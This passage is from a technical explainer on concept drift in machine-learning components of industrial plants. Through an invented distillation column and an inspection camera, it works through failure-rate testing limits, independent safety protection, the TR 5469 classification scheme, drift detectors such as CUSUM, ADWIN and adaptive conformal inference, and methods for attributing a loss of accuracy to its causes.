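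A pressure gauge would distinguish these two plants. But the same argument would apply to two plants with identical temperatures and pressures and a different third substance in the feed. It applies whenever something that affects the correct output is missing from the inputs. Engineers can reduce the number of missing influences, but they cannot tell from the data whether they have found them all.

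Input checks are still worthwhile because many changes that alter the relation also disturb the inputs, and a drift detector can pick up those disturbances. In plant B, though, only laboratory samples would reveal the error, because they would average 0.1 points above the estimates.

TR 5469 gives a similar example from machine safety, in which a model uses a distance sensor to judge how close a worker may safely come to a machine. If somebody increases the machine's speed, which is not an input to the model, the safe distance grows although the sensor readings stay the same. The example is better than the definition before it, which describes concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and output accompanied by a change in the distribution of inputs.

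### Failures too rare to test for

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate, even with correct outputs and an unchanged plant. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, sorts these functions into four levels. A *safety function*, such as an emergency stop, is one whose failure could directly raise the risk of harm. For functions that work continuously, the boundary between the second and third levels is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

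Assume that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no failures in n hours is exp(−λn). The largest rate that would still give a 5 percent chance of a failure-free test is the 95 percent upper bound:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, engineers can support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. To support a claim of at most one failure per 10 million hours, they need 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years.

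Littlewood and Strigini asked how strongly a good test result should change someone's beliefs. For an observer with no previous opinion about the failure rate, they calculated that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability is 99 percent for the next 10 hours but only 50 percent for the next 1,000. An observer with a strong and well-founded belief in the system could claim a higher probability, but most of that confidence would come from the belief rather than from the test.

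A developer's good record does not justify enough of that belief either. If a method has produced an acceptable system in all n earlier projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 90 percent after eight successes. Fixing faults during testing helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

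All of this applies to conventional software too, but for a learned component the assumption of a constant failure rate is harder to justify. A thousand identical columns could collect the 30 million hours in about 3.4 years, but in that time the thermometer in the invented column would drift to reading 4.1 degrees too low, and the model's estimates would be 0.82 points too low. The early hours would therefore be collected under different conditions from the late ones. Retraining could correct the error, but the new model would have no failure-free hours of its own. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary programs, where a correction can introduce a new fault.

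Simulation can replace some of the waiting. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method for deciding if an output is correct can be trusted. For example, a column simulated at constant pressure would never produce the winter error, however long it ran. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed at most a 1 in 10 million chance of failing each time it had to act, while the limit for a later British reactor design was 1 in a billion.

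### Letting other equipment carry the claim

*Design for Validation*, written about digital flight controls, recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. A plant can follow this advice by adding protection that is independent of the learned component, so that the strongest claims do not have to rest on that component.

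Suppose a controller in the invented plant uses the estimate to set the heating, and a badly wrong estimate could lead to dangerous overpressure. A separate pressure switch, with its own sensor, cuts off the heat. If the controller causes such a situation at most once in 10,000 hours, and the switch fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the combined rate is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

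Now the controller needs to run for only 30,000 hours without failure, which takes about 3.4 years on one column or four months on ten. Regular tests and records of many similar devices can provide evidence of the switch's reliability. Drift still matters, because if the controller failed ten times as often in winter, the combined failure rate would also be ten times higher. A cautious engineer could assume from the start that the controller is much less reliable and use a more reliable switch.

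Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe three arrangements from the draft of TR 5469:

- **Back-up:** when a monitor detects unsafe conditions, a simpler system built without AI takes over, or the equipment switches off.
- **Supervision:** a separate function allows the learned component to act only within safe limits.
- **Redundancy:** several learned components vote, or the system combines their outputs.

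TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits in a supervised system can restrict the machine-learning component so much that it no longer has any benefit. For slow processes, the limits must also leave time to act, because a hot column does not cool immediately when the heat is turned off.

Redundancy is the weakest of these against drift if the components learned from similar data. Suppose two inspection models each miss 20 percent of defects in low sun and none in normal light, and 5 percent of defective parts pass in low sun. Each model misses 1 percent overall. If their mistakes were fully independent, both would miss 0.01 percent of defects. But even if they are independent within low sun, the share that both miss is

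0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.2 percent

That is 20 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation, given for programs that separate teams had written for the same task, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, even though the teams may work independently. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and types of sensor. Different sensors probably help most when the change is physical, since low sun would not affect a device that measures the surface by touch.

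The same caution applies to the pressure switch. The multiplication is valid only if the causes of the controller's failures do not also make the switch more likely to fail. A shared sensor or a maintenance error affecting both devices would violate that condition.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, but concluded that the combined evidence still fell short of the most extreme requirements. In 2011 they denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect. Independent protection probably makes a sufficient claim possible for many plants. It helps less where the learned component is itself the protection, such as a gas detector that has to recognize a leak. The plant then needs either a second, conventional detector or a more modest claim.

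### What a proof about a neural network covers

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The proof is easy for the column's formula because the estimate rises steadily with temperature. Checking the estimate at 88 and 96 °C proves that it stays between 0.6 and 2.2 percent for every temperature in that range.

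A neural network needs more work. Many networks consist of units that output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 2:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

One method calculates a range for each unit and then combines the ranges. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x. A more exact method treats the cases separately. For x up to 1, the second term is zero and y equals x. Above 1, y is always 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. But the number of cases can grow very quickly, because each unit can be active or inactive. Fifty units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, though good software can rule out many of them without examining each one.

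For classifiers, engineers often try to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the decision. According to TR 5469, such proofs exist, but extending them to large networks was still difficult in 2024. Such a proof shows that a decision is stable but not that it is correct, since a model that classified every part as intact would also satisfy it.

A proof about a frozen model stays valid because the model does not change. Such a proof can be very useful for establishing a limit on the output, such as the maximum heat a controller will ever request. That limit holds even if the thermometer has drifted, as long as the reading stays within the range the proof covers.

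A proof about a model's output does not show that the output is still accurate. Engineers could prove that the column's estimator reports more than 2.0 percent whenever the input is above 95 °C. The proof would be as valid in winter as in summer, but in winter the product would exceed the limit from 94.5 °C. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem for conventional programs, where a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. They also noted in 2011 that the profession did not collect figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

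### How TR 5469 approaches AI in safety functions

TR 5469 appeared in January 2024. Egawa and Mariani report that its developers worked with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. As a technical report, it offers information and methods rather than binding requirements. When it came out, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it.

The ISO/IEC document covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Its example classification scheme sorts each application by its influence on safety. The plant examples in the table are illustrations.

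| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A learned gas detector that closes a valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in that system |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing a safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions in the resulting function | A tool that helps to design a shutdown function |
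| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller whose mistakes make the pressure switch act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A sorting camera on a separate computer |

The scheme also places each component in one of three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and engineers can identify suitable ones. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. At level D, the component cannot affect the safety function, so existing safety principles are enough for every class. At all other levels, Class II needs its own set of requirements, and Class III has no accepted route.

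In this scheme, only a level D component may keep learning during operation. The software that adjusts the column's constant term a₀ after each laboratory sample would therefore be acceptable only if its mistakes could not affect a safety function. One reason for the restriction, according to TR 5469, is that as a model changes, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

For Class II components, TR 5469 connects the test data to the plant's hazard analysis, a systematic search for events that could cause harm. Engineers check whether

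- every dangerous situation in the analysis has corresponding data;
- the test data include all reasonable variations of that situation;
- there are enough sufficiently different examples;
- the results stay stable when an input varies in ways that should not matter.

For a camera that detects people near a machine, the method would mean collecting images of workers in low sun, in different clothing and partly behind equipment, then checking that small differences in brightness do not cause the model to miss a person. Average accuracy over all images would not be enough. The method is only as complete as the hazard analysis, and TR 5469 acknowledges that a model can drift even after a comprehensive analysis. It recommends planning for updates from the earliest stages of design and collecting performance data during operation.

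Much is left to the engineers' judgement, including how much test data is enough and how much drift a safety function can tolerate. Class I status also doesn't guarantee correct results. The column's formula could well qualify, because it contains only three numbers and engineers could check them against the chemistry of the mixture. Its results would still be 0.1 points too low in winter unless the person checking it asked what pressure the column had been running at.

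## Detecting a change and finding its cause

In winter, the estimates for the invented column are 0.1 points too low, but nothing on the operators' screens looks unusual. Engineers have to detect such an error before they can look for its cause. What a drift detector can find depends mainly on what it monitors.

| What the detector monitors | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
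| Inputs | Old and new input data | New operating conditions and many sensor faults | Relation shifts that leave the inputs looking normal |
| Errors | Reference measurements | Any lasting loss of accuracy in the cases that someone checks | Errors in cases that nobody checks |
| The model's confidence | A model with well-calibrated confidence | Inputs unlike the training data | Errors made with high confidence |
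| Difference between two sensors | A second sensor in the same place | Drift in one of the two | Drift common to both, and changes in the process itself |

### Comparing old and new inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one input at a time. For every value x, software calculates the share of old readings below x and the share of new readings below x. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

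D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If nothing has changed and there are n readings in each group, D exceeds a limit of about 1.36 × √(2/n) in 5 percent of tests. Suppose the column's temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 degrees in summer, and the lower pressure in winter shifts them all down by 0.5 degrees. D is then about 0.10. With 1,000 readings from each season, the limit is 0.06 and the test raises an alarm. With 100, the limit is 0.19 and it probably does not.

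With very large samples, the test instead flags shifts too small to matter. With a million readings in each group, the limit is about 0.002, so the test would flag a shift of 0.02 degrees, which changes the estimate by only 0.004 points. The formula also requires independent readings. Temperatures recorded a second apart are nearly identical, so a million of them contain far less information than a million independent readings, and false alarms become common.

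Operators can unintentionally prevent this test from detecting the change by warming the column until the estimate returns to its usual value. No test of the temperatures can then find the error, as with the two plants that had identical temperature records.

A model with several inputs needs a test that also covers their combinations. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, uses a measure of similarity between readings:

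MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Suppose temperature and pressure used to be either both low or both high, equally often. Now one is always low when the other is high. Each input is still low half the time, so separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detect no change in either. Let the similarity of two readings be 1 if both values match, 0.5 if one matches and 0.25 if neither does. Within either the old or the new data, the average similarity is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. Between an old reading and a new one, exactly one value always matches, so the average is 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. It would be zero if the distributions were identical.

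Engineers can check whether an MMD² value is too large to be chance by repeatedly shuffling the old and new readings together, splitting them into two groups, and recalculating it. The result depends on how they define similarity between readings, and many irrelevant inputs can hide a change in an important one.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes drift as statistical dependence between data and time. Engineers can therefore test for drift by training a classifier to distinguish old readings from new ones. If it does better than chance on readings held back from training, the inputs have changed. This test would detect drift in the wind-tunnel gas recordings, because one can tell from their sensor baselines when the laboratory made them.

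Hinder and colleagues point out that one sample can contain drift while another from the same source and period does not, if the two were taken at different frequencies. For example, a thermometer read only once a day, at 6 a.m., would never record the afternoon heat.

### Adding up errors with CUSUM

Reference measurements allow engineers to monitor the error itself. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the errors so that a small but persistent one becomes noticeable. After each laboratory sample from the column, software takes the laboratory value minus the estimate as the error and updates a total, S:

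S = max(0, S + error − 0.05)

S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 0.5. Even when the estimates are right on average, individual errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 0.05 is an *allowance* that usually keeps S low despite this scatter.

If we ignore the scatter, a sudden error of 0.24 points adds 0.19 to S at each sample. S becomes 0.19, then 0.38, then 0.57, so the alarm sounds at the third sample, within a day.

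The thermometer's gradual drift takes much longer to detect. It adds 0.02 points of error a month, so the error takes 2.5 months to exceed the allowance. With three samples a day, S reaches 0.5 about three weeks later, 3.2 months after the drift began, when the error is only about 0.065 points. With one sample a week, the alarm comes after about 6 months, when the error is about 0.12 points.

Scatter often brings the alarm forward, because a run of high values can push S up before the average error reaches 0.05. The same runs cause false alarms when nothing has changed. For independent, normally distributed errors and this allowance, a standard approximation gives the average number of samples before a false alarm as

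2 × (eᵇ − b − 1), where b = h / 0.10 + 1.166

and h is the alarm threshold. The table compares the threshold of 0.5 with one of 1.0. The detection times again ignore scatter.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden error of 0.24 points | Third sample | Sixth sample |
| Gradual drift, three samples a day | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |
| Gradual drift, one sample a week | About 6 months | About 7 months |
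| Average time to a false alarm, three samples a day | 10 months | 129 years |

The higher threshold looks like the better choice for this column. It delays detection of the sudden error by one day and of the gradual one by about ten days, but almost eliminates false alarms. The figure of 129 years is too optimistic, however, because successive samples often share the same feed. Their errors tend to have the same sign for days, so false alarms come sooner than the formula predicts.

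A detector with the lower threshold gives one false alarm every 10 months, but plants often run many models. *MLOps for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemical plant with 50. If each model had its own detector with that threshold, the plant would get about five false alarms a month.

The calculation so far detects only estimates that are too low. To detect estimates that are too high, such as those after a double correction of the thermometer, the plant needs another total with the sign of the error reversed. Using both totals doubles the number of false alarms. Because of the allowance, a constant error of 0.04 points raises an alarm only by chance.

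### Letting the data set the window

CUSUM works best when engineers know roughly how large an error they want to find. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't require that choice. It keeps a window of recent errors, tries many ways of dividing it into an older and a newer part, and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and discards the older part. For errors between 0 and 1, the simplest version uses

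ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the older and newer parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step.

Suppose inspectors check the hypothetical camera's decisions as its error rate rises from 1.45 to 4.6 percent. With δ = 0.05, this version of ADWIN needs about 14,800 checked images on each side of the change to detect it. Versions that account for the low variance of rare errors need far fewer.

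The division that triggers the alarm also shows roughly when the change happened, which helps an engineer search the maintenance log. But after discarding the older errors, ADWIN compares new errors only with the recent level. A component can therefore get worse in several steps, with one alarm for each, and then stay inaccurate without any further alarm. A fixed limit on the error avoids this.

Detectors of this kind also depend on which cases people check. If inspectors re-examine only the parts that a camera rejects, they will notice an increase in false alarms but not in missed defects, so they also need to check a random sample of accepted parts. *From Data to Decisions* (Argesanu and Andreescu, 2023) describes a pipeline inspection system in which experts can overrule a crack-detection model, and a dashboard shows their decisions beside the model's. If experts reviewed only the cases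 where the model had low confidence, the record would contain few of its high-confidence mistakes.

### Confidence and second sensors

A model's confidence is available immediately, without laboratory samples. Jourdan and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence to trigger data collection and retraining, and uncertain predictions to trigger a manual inspection. Their gas-sensor tests showed that this works only if the confidence remains meaningful after drift.

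A more basic limit is that monitoring a classifier's confidence cannot detect a change in the correct output for a given input. A typical frozen classifier gives the same confidence every time it receives the same input, so monitoring its confidence is an indirect way of monitoring its inputs. The column's formula does not calculate a confidence.

Argesanu and Andreescu use the distribution of the crack model's scores together with checks before and after each prediction. One filter rejects inputs outside the permitted range. A later safeguard flags predictions made from data the software cropped to fit the model and bars them from use in safety-critical automation. They report almost no downtime over several years, but this measures the system's availability, not its accuracy.

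A second sensor gives more direct evidence of drift. Suppose the column has another thermometer beside the first, and the difference between their hourly readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. If the hourly differences are independent, their 24-hour average has a standard deviation of 0.2 / √24 ≈ 0.04 degrees. An alarm set at three times that, 0.12 degrees, would detect the drift after about 1.2 months, well before CUSUM would. This comparison would also work if a controller held the first thermometer's reading constant.

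When two thermometers disagree, engineers can't tell from the readings alone which one is wrong. Adding a third usually lets them identify the faulty one, unless two drift together, as sensors of the same type and age may do. Even working sensors can give different readings for the same physical state, as Faubel and colleagues note, so engineers should record the normal difference at installation. A second thermometer would not reveal the pressure error, because both would measure the temperature correctly.

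### Harmful and harmless drift

An alarm from an input detector shows that the data have changed, but not that the model has become less accurate. If the invented column runs at 93 °C more often than before and the formula is still correct at that temperature, the change is harmless. In the Munich heating network, retraining helped least in the year with the most drift alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define a shift as harmful if it raises the model's risk, or average loss, by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance. They trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Some distortions were harmless. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably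 the mildest distortion. In another test, which used a different model and photographs with three levels of added fog, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful.

A visual check would be an unreliable way to decide which changes matter. The tolerance has to suit the decision that depends on the model. An error of 0.10 percentage points matters if the column's product is close to the 2.0 percent impurity limit, but probably not if the product usually contains 1.2 percent impurity.

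### Tracking risk with a limit on false alarms

Repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, 20 tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with *confidence sequences*, which are confidence limits that remain valid however often someone checks them. Their procedure has four steps:

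1. Calculate an upper limit for the model's risk under the original conditions, using held-back cases.
2. Add the tolerance.
3. Recalculate a lower limit for the average risk since deployment whenever a new correct output arrives.
4. Raise an alarm if this lower limit exceeds the total from step 2.

If each of the two limits has a 2.5 percent chance of failing, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. This guarantee holds for any type of model, and one version also covers data that keep changing. It requires independent cases, a loss with a known maximum, and the correct outputs, which may arrive late.

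A simple version for the column shows how much the guarantee raises the alarm level. An estimate counts as a miss if it differs from the laboratory value by more than 0.2 points. With a scatter of 0.10, about 4.6 percent of estimates miss when there is no drift. If engineers hold back 270 summer samples, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 8.3 percentage points, so the upper limit on the miss rate is about 12.8 percent. Adding a tolerance of 5 percentage points puts the alarm level at 17.8 percent.

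To allow for repeated checks, engineers can divide the 2.5 percent allowance among all future samples. Sample t receives

δₜ = 0.025 × 6 / (π²t²)

and the lower limit is the observed share of misses minus √[ln(1/δₜ) / (2t)]. A sudden error of 0.24 points raises the share of misses to about 65.5 percent. If it is present from the first day, the alarm comes after about 23 samples, or nearly eight days, compared with three samples for CUSUM. The winter pressure error alone raises misses to about 16 percent. That is 11 points above normal, more than twice the tolerance, but it is still below the alarm level of 17.8 percent, so this version would probably never detect it. With more held-back samples, the margin would be smaller and the alarm level lower.

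The delay is much longer if the model has worked well for some time, because step 3 averages over all cases since deployment. If the 0.24-point error begins after a year of good results, this version needs about 570 more samples to detect it, which takes more than six months. The tighter confidence limits that Podkopaev and Ramdas use would shorten the delay, but the old results would still dilute the new ones.

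As a remedy, they describe starting a new test at every sample and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ samples before a false alarm, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. With δ = 0.05, that is only 20 samples, or about a week for the column. To guarantee an average of at least a year, δ has to be about 0.0009.

Later work also considers detection delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a method with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) limits false alarms and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner.

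### Prediction intervals that adjust to drift

An operator may find a range more useful than an alarm. *Conformal prediction* turns an estimate into an interval based on the sizes of past errors. If 90 percent of the column's recent errors were smaller than 0.16 points, the software reports the estimate plus or minus 0.16 points. With enough past cases, the interval contains the laboratory value about 90 percent of the time, provided that the order of the cases carries no information, a condition that drift violates.

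Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval after each reference measurement. They start with a target miss rate α, here 0.10, and adjust a working value αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

The value of errₜ is 1 if the laboratory value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, while a success raises αₜ, which allows the next interval to narrow slightly. The step size γ sets how quickly αₜ changes. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005.

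The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. The misses can therefore never get far ahead of the target or far behind it. When αₜ starts at 0.10, the average miss rate after T samples differs from 0.10 by at most

(0.90 + γ) / (γT)

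With γ = 0.005, this is 181 / T. After a year of three samples a day, the guarantee allows a deviation of 16.5 percentage points, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 26.5 percent. Limiting the deviation to one percentage point would take about 16.5 years. With γ = 0.05, it would take less than two years, but the interval's width would change more erratically.

These limits are for the worst case. Gibbs and Candès applied the method to the volatility of 12 shares with γ = 0.005, and it performed well for all of them. In the four examples they show, intervals without the adjustment clearly failed. Over periods of about two years, the coverage of the adjusted intervals differed from the 90 percent target by no more than chance would explain.

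The guarantee covers the long-run average, not each prediction. Starting from αₜ = 0.10 with γ = 0.005, the column's interval could miss 23 times in a row, over nearly eight days, before it became infinitely wide. The interval is also centered on the original estimate and does not correct it. If the estimate were always 0.24 points too low, the interval would have to grow from plus or minus 0.16 to about plus or minus 0.37 to contain 90 percent of laboratory values. Widening this large is a sign of drift, but an engineer still has to find the offset.

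### Monitoring in working plants

Faubel and colleagues describe three industrial sites: an electronics factory with 20 inspection models, a metal producer with 10 models including soft sensors, and the chemical plant with 50 models that detect unusual behaviour. At all three, people decided when to update a model. Drift detection can inform that decision, but it did not trigger retraining automatically.

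They recommend *autoencoders* for finding serious problems in incoming data. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then reproduce it. It reproduces unfamiliar combinations of readings much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between input and output suggests unusual data. A replaced camera could cause such a difference even if the products have not changed.

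Faubel and colleagues compare the sites by their models, update frequency and retraining methods, but not by detection delay or false-alarm rate. A plant can measure both using its own records. To measure the false-alarm rate, engineers run the detector on records from a period when laboratory samples confirmed that the model was accurate, and count the alarms. To measure the delay, they add an artificial fault to the same records, for example by lowering the recorded temperatures by 0.1 degrees a month, and repeat the test from many starting dates. This test omits the reactions of operators and controllers, which could hide the same fault in the running plant.

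### Splitting a loss of accuracy

After an alarm, engineers need to know whether the component is meeting more difficult cases or has become worse at familiar ones. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the change in average loss between input shift and relation shift. They do this by calculating the loss for a shared mix of inputs that are common in both periods. If p and q are the old and new frequencies of an input, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

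p × q / (p + q)

Suppose the camera takes more images in low sun than it used to, and its lens has also become scratched. The engineers compare the earlier and later periods separately for each type of light.

| | Normal light | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images before | 95% | 5% |
| Share of images now | 60% | 40% |
| Shared mix | 89% | 11% |
| Error rate before | 1% | 10% |
| Error rate now | 2% | 12% |

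The camera's overall error has risen from 1.45 to 6.00 percent. Three steps account for the increase:

- Changing from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old error rates, raises the error from 1.45 to 1.97 percent.
- Changing to the new error rates, with the shared mix, raises it to 3.08 percent.
- Changing to the new mix, with the new error rates, raises it to 6.00 percent.

The change in light therefore accounts for 0.52 + 2.92 = 3.44 points, and the change within each type of light accounts for 1.11 points, so shading the camera would probably help more than replacing the lens.

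The exact division depends on the mix used for the middle step. The change in error rates would account for 1.05 points with the old mix and 1.40 with the new one. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little when they defined the shared mix differently. They have too many inputs to use a table like the one above, so they train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

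In one of their tests, the model lacked a relevant input, as the column's model lacked pressure. They trained it on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, and deliberately left out education. The model was right for 70 percent of people there but only 61 percent in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to relation shift. When they added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

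The method requires correct outputs from both periods and inputs that overlap. If every winter temperature were below the summer range, engineers could not compare the model's performance at the same temperature in both seasons. The method also distinguishes only two broad categories of change. In the column, where temperature is the only input, thermometer drift and low pressure both change the impurity that corresponds to a given reading. The method would classify their combined effect as relation shift, without showing how much each contributed.

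### Tracing the loss to a mechanism

Suppose the column's thermometer stops drifting after its first year, when it reads 1.2 degrees too low. In the second winter, the pressure falls as before. The thermometer's error lowers the estimate by 0.24 points and the drop in pressure lowers it by another 0.10, so the total error is 0.34 points.

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses a *causal graph* to separate causes like these. The graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the column, composition and pressure determine the true temperature, which determines the thermometer reading. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule by which its direct causes determine its distribution. Between the first summer and the second winter, the distribution of pressure and the rule linking true temperature to the reading changed, but the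 physics of boiling did not.

To measure how much each cause contributes, engineers replace the old mechanisms one at a time with the new ones and record what changes. The measured contributions can depend on the order of replacement. For example, the error of 0.34 points gives a squared error of 0.1156. If engineers introduce the thermometer fault first, it contributes 0.24² = 0.0576 and the pressure contributes the remaining 0.0580. If they introduce the pressure change first, it contributes 0.10² = 0.0100 and the thermometer fault contributes 0.1056.

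The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. It assigns 0.0816 to the thermometer and 0.0340 to the pressure, or 71 and 29 percent of the total. Two mechanisms have only two orders, but exact calculations require much more computation for larger systems. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations of old and new.

Budhathoki and colleagues explain changes in the data, not in a model's accuracy. A small change in the data could affect accuracy more than a large change in an input that the model ignores. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the same averaging to the model's loss. It estimates the loss for each combination of old and new mechanisms by reweighting the recorded cases.

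One test of this method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and applied to 250 cases from the South. Some older patients had been removed from the training data, which created a known difference in age. The method attributed 29.5 percent of the increase in error to age. Adding more older patients from the Midwest and retraining the model shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6 percent. This worked better than adding the 250 southern cases to the training data. The result is encouraging for plants with few laboratory samples, but it comes from a single medical example with a partly artificial shift.

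The method requires engineers to know the causal graph and have data on every variable in it, and the new values must lie within the range of the old ones. The direction of the arrows in the graph also matters. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the loss rises by the same amount whether the input causes the output or the output causes the input, but the correct attribution differs. In fault prediction, a cracked bearing causes vibration, so a graph with the arrow from vibration to crack could lead engineers to attribute the rise in loss to the wrong mechanism.

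A graph learned from data is weaker evidence than one based on knowledge of the plant. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) applies the method of Budhathoki and colleagues to a learned graph, but Zhang and colleagues warn that observational data alone generally cannot reveal the causal structure. Engineers can draw many of the graph's arrows from piping diagrams and control plans. These graphs cannot contain loops, but engineers can represent a control loop by treating successive readings of a temperature as separate variables.

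### Locating drift in the data

Sometimes drift affects only part of the data. Hinder and colleagues call finding that part *drift localization*. For an inspection camera, it could be images of one new product or images taken at a certain time of day. Engineers can look for such groups by using a classifier to distinguish earlier images from later ones and checking which images it confidently identifies as later. This requires no correct outputs, but it does require enough data from both periods, and it does not show whether the change in those images is harmful.

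Localization is less useful for the column's thermometer. Hinder and colleagues point out that a degrading sensor can change every reading collected after the fault begins, so finding the affected readings explains little. Engineers then need what these researchers call a *drift explanation*, an understandable description of what has changed and how. For the thermometer, that explanation would be that it reads 1.2 degrees lower than a reference at every temperature.

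### Separating the thermometer from the pressure

In the second winter, a mixture with 2.00 percent impurity is at 94.5 °C. The faulty thermometer shows 93.3 °C, so the formula gives 1.66 percent. The laboratory value shows that the error is 0.34 percentage points, but not how much of it comes from each cause.

The engineers check the timestamps, recent maintenance and the laboratory's method before taking the instruments apart. A sample matched with a temperature from the wrong hour could look like drift. Faubel and colleagues recommend storing equipment numbers, sensor settings and collection conditions with the data, partly to help locate faults.

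A technician then places a recently calibrated reference thermometer at the same point in the column. It shows 94.5 °C, which is 1.2 degrees higher than the installed one. The thermometer's share of the error is

0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24 percentage points

With the correct temperature, the formula gives 1.90 percent, leaving an error of 0.10 points. The pressure gauge shows that the pressure has fallen, which is known to change the boiling point by 0.5 degrees. This accounts for the remaining 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 points. The reference thermometer measures the true temperature, the variable that the causal method was missing.

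One laboratory sample is not enough for this calculation, because its scatter of 0.10 points is as large as the pressure error. Taking 27 independent samples over nine days reduces the uncertainty of the average error to about ±0.04 points. If the reference thermometer is accurate to 0.1 degrees, it adds at most 0.02 points of uncertainty, and the remaining error of 0.10 points is still clearly different from zero. If the pressure gauge had shown no change, the engineers would next check the feed composition and ask another laboratory to analyse some of the samples.

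## Recalibration, retraining and fallback

The engineers of the invented column now know that the thermometer causes 0.24 points of the second winter's error and the low pressure causes the other 0.10. Their options, roughly from the smallest change to the largest, are to recalibrate the thermometer, add a correction to the estimate, refit the model on recent data, give it pressure as an input, or replace it with another kind of model. The smallest change that removes the cause is usually the best, because larger ones need more data and invalidate more of the earlier tests.

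### From a new calibration to a new model

Recalibrating the thermometer removes its share of the error in every season and leaves the model as the engineers tested it, but the error due to pressure remains. A technician may have to wait for a shutdown to reach the sensor.

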